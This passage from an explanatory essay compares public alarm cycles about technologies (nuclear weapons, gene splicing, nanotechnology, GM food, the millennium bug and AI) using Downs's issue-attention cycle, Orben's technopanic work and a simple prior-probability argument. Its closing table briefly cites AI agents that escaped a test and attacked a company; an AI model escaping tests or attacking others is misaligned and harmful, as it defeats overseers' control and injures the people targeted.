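Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of a crisis follows changes in real conditions less than it follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom. Anthony Downs, an American economist, called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages, which Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, lists:

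1. The problem exists, but mainly experts and campaigners notice it.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters what Downs called a "twilight realm", in which interest returns only now and then.

None of the three alarms fits Downs's pattern perfectly. Grey goo never reached the stage of costly solutions, because scientists turned to other risks first. Interest in GM food fell after shops had given many customers what they wanted. Interest in the millennium bug ended because the date had passed, whether or not people were bored with it. AI looks closer to the pattern from 2023 to 2025, when excitement about a pause and about treating the risk as a global priority was followed by resistance to the cost of regulation. The story's return in 2026 could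 be one of the occasional revivals Downs described or the start of longer-lasting interest.

If Downs's model is right, the decline in official talk of catastrophe after 2023 did not mean that AI had become safer, and the flood of stories in September 2026 did not by itself mean that it had become more dangerous. Attention can still have lasting effects. Hogwood found that organisations were most active during the peak of public concern or just after it, so campaigners have good reason to keep a specific proposal ready for when the news arrives.

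In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben describes a different cycle, in fears about what new media do to children. In 1941 an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Comics, television, video games and social media later raised similar worries. In Orben's account, people become alarmed, politicians gain credit by showing concern and ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again with little theory to build on. Before they have useful results, a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

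Technology advocates often use this history to dismiss present concerns. In 2020 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opened a podcast with Orben by complaining about generations of "fear mongers" (ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020)). But Orben does not argue that every fear is groundless. Her main complaint is that research is too slow to help governments. The University of Cambridge reports that she and a colleague later warned that research on harms from digital technology, including AI, moves too slowly for society to hold companies to account. Her examples, such as radio, also concern children's leisure, not the risk of human extinction.

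### The technopanic argument

People call a burst of public fear about a new technology a "technopanic" when they think the fear is out of proportion to the danger. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley applied the term to warnings of extinction from AI. They argued that news organisations had competed to publish the most outlandish claims, ending with a June 2023 TIME cover that read "The End of Humanity". They feared that frightened politicians would pass rules that blocked useful inventions.

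They suggested several signs of a technopanic, including quasi-religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and failure to discuss the drawbacks of those controls. The last sign is a fair test of any proposal, but the others describe how a warning sounds and can't show whether it is true. Someone with good evidence of a deadly danger would probably also ask for sweeping controls.

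Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors accept that a technology can be the subject of a technopanic and still be harmful, and that AI can pose real threats. Their claim that existential risk "gets most of the attention" is less convincing. In the 27-country count, only about 7 per cent of the articles about AI harms mentioned it, though many of those may have been unusually prominent.

*Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on fear of technology in psychology, claims that history has repeatedly shown early concerns about a technology to be exaggerated, and then wrong once most people use it. Leaded petrol is a clear counterexample. Public health experts correctly warned in the 1920s that it would poison people, but manufacturers sold it around the world for decades. Asbestos has a similar history.

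### How much should past false alarms count?

Past false alarms are a good reason to begin with some doubt about a new one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 comparable alarms had turned out to be right. Someone who knew nothing else about the latest alarm should then give it a 5 per cent chance of being right, a starting estimate called a prior probability. If new evidence is four times as likely to appear if the alarm is right as if it is wrong, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 per cent. Someone who had started at 50 per cent would reach 80 per cent on the same evidence. The record of past alarms therefore makes a large difference to the answer, but the new evidence still needs to be examined.

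The estimated chance that a new alarm is justified also depends on which past alarms we count. A list of radio, comics and grey goo gives a low estimate, while one that includes leaded petrol and asbestos gives a higher one. Successful repairs can also make a real danger look like a false alarm, as with the millennium bug, which people partly fixed.

Every past warning that humanity was about to die out has been wrong, but nobody would be alive to record a correct one, so this record is less reassuring than it looks. Warnings about smaller disasters have a mixed record, which is more informative.

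History is more useful for asking why each alarm ended and whether the same thing could happen with AI. The table's fourth column lists people, sincere or not, who stood to gain if others believed the warning.

| Alarm | Who raised it | What they could show at the time | Who stood to gain | How coverage ended | What policy followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Physicists who had built the bomb, then mass campaigns | The destruction of Hiroshima, fallout from tests, and later climate models | Peace groups; the physicists had no product to sell | It fell after the Cold War but returns with each crisis | A partial test ban in 1963 and later arms treaties, but no freeze |
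| Gene splicing | Biologists who did the work | That bacteria could copy foreign DNA, but no epidemic | Nobody obvious, though Stanford sought a patent on the technique | Feared epidemics did not come, and companies began selling products | A partial pause of about seven months, then safety rules |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler, Joy and campaigners, then newspapers citing Prince Charles | A calculation, but no self-copying machine | Campaign groups and novelists | Scientists set grey goo aside, and attention moved to toxic particles | Official reviews and more safety research, but no ban |
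| GM food | Environmental groups, organic farmers and newspapers | Unlabelled imports and a disputed rat study | Organic farmers and newspapers competing for readers | It declined after shops removed the ingredients | Labelling rules, delayed planting in Britain and a European halt to approvals until 2004 |
| Millennium bug | Programmers, consultants and governments | Real date errors in software, and forecasts of chip failures that proved far too high | Consultants and companies selling repairs | The date passed without serious disruption | Huge spending on repairs and laws limiting companies' liability |
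| AI | Researchers, company executives and campaigners | Agents that escaped a test and attacked a company, but nothing close to extinction | Possibly AI companies, as well as campaign groups and authors | It had not ended by late 2026 | Summits, some state laws and voluntary promises, but no general pause |
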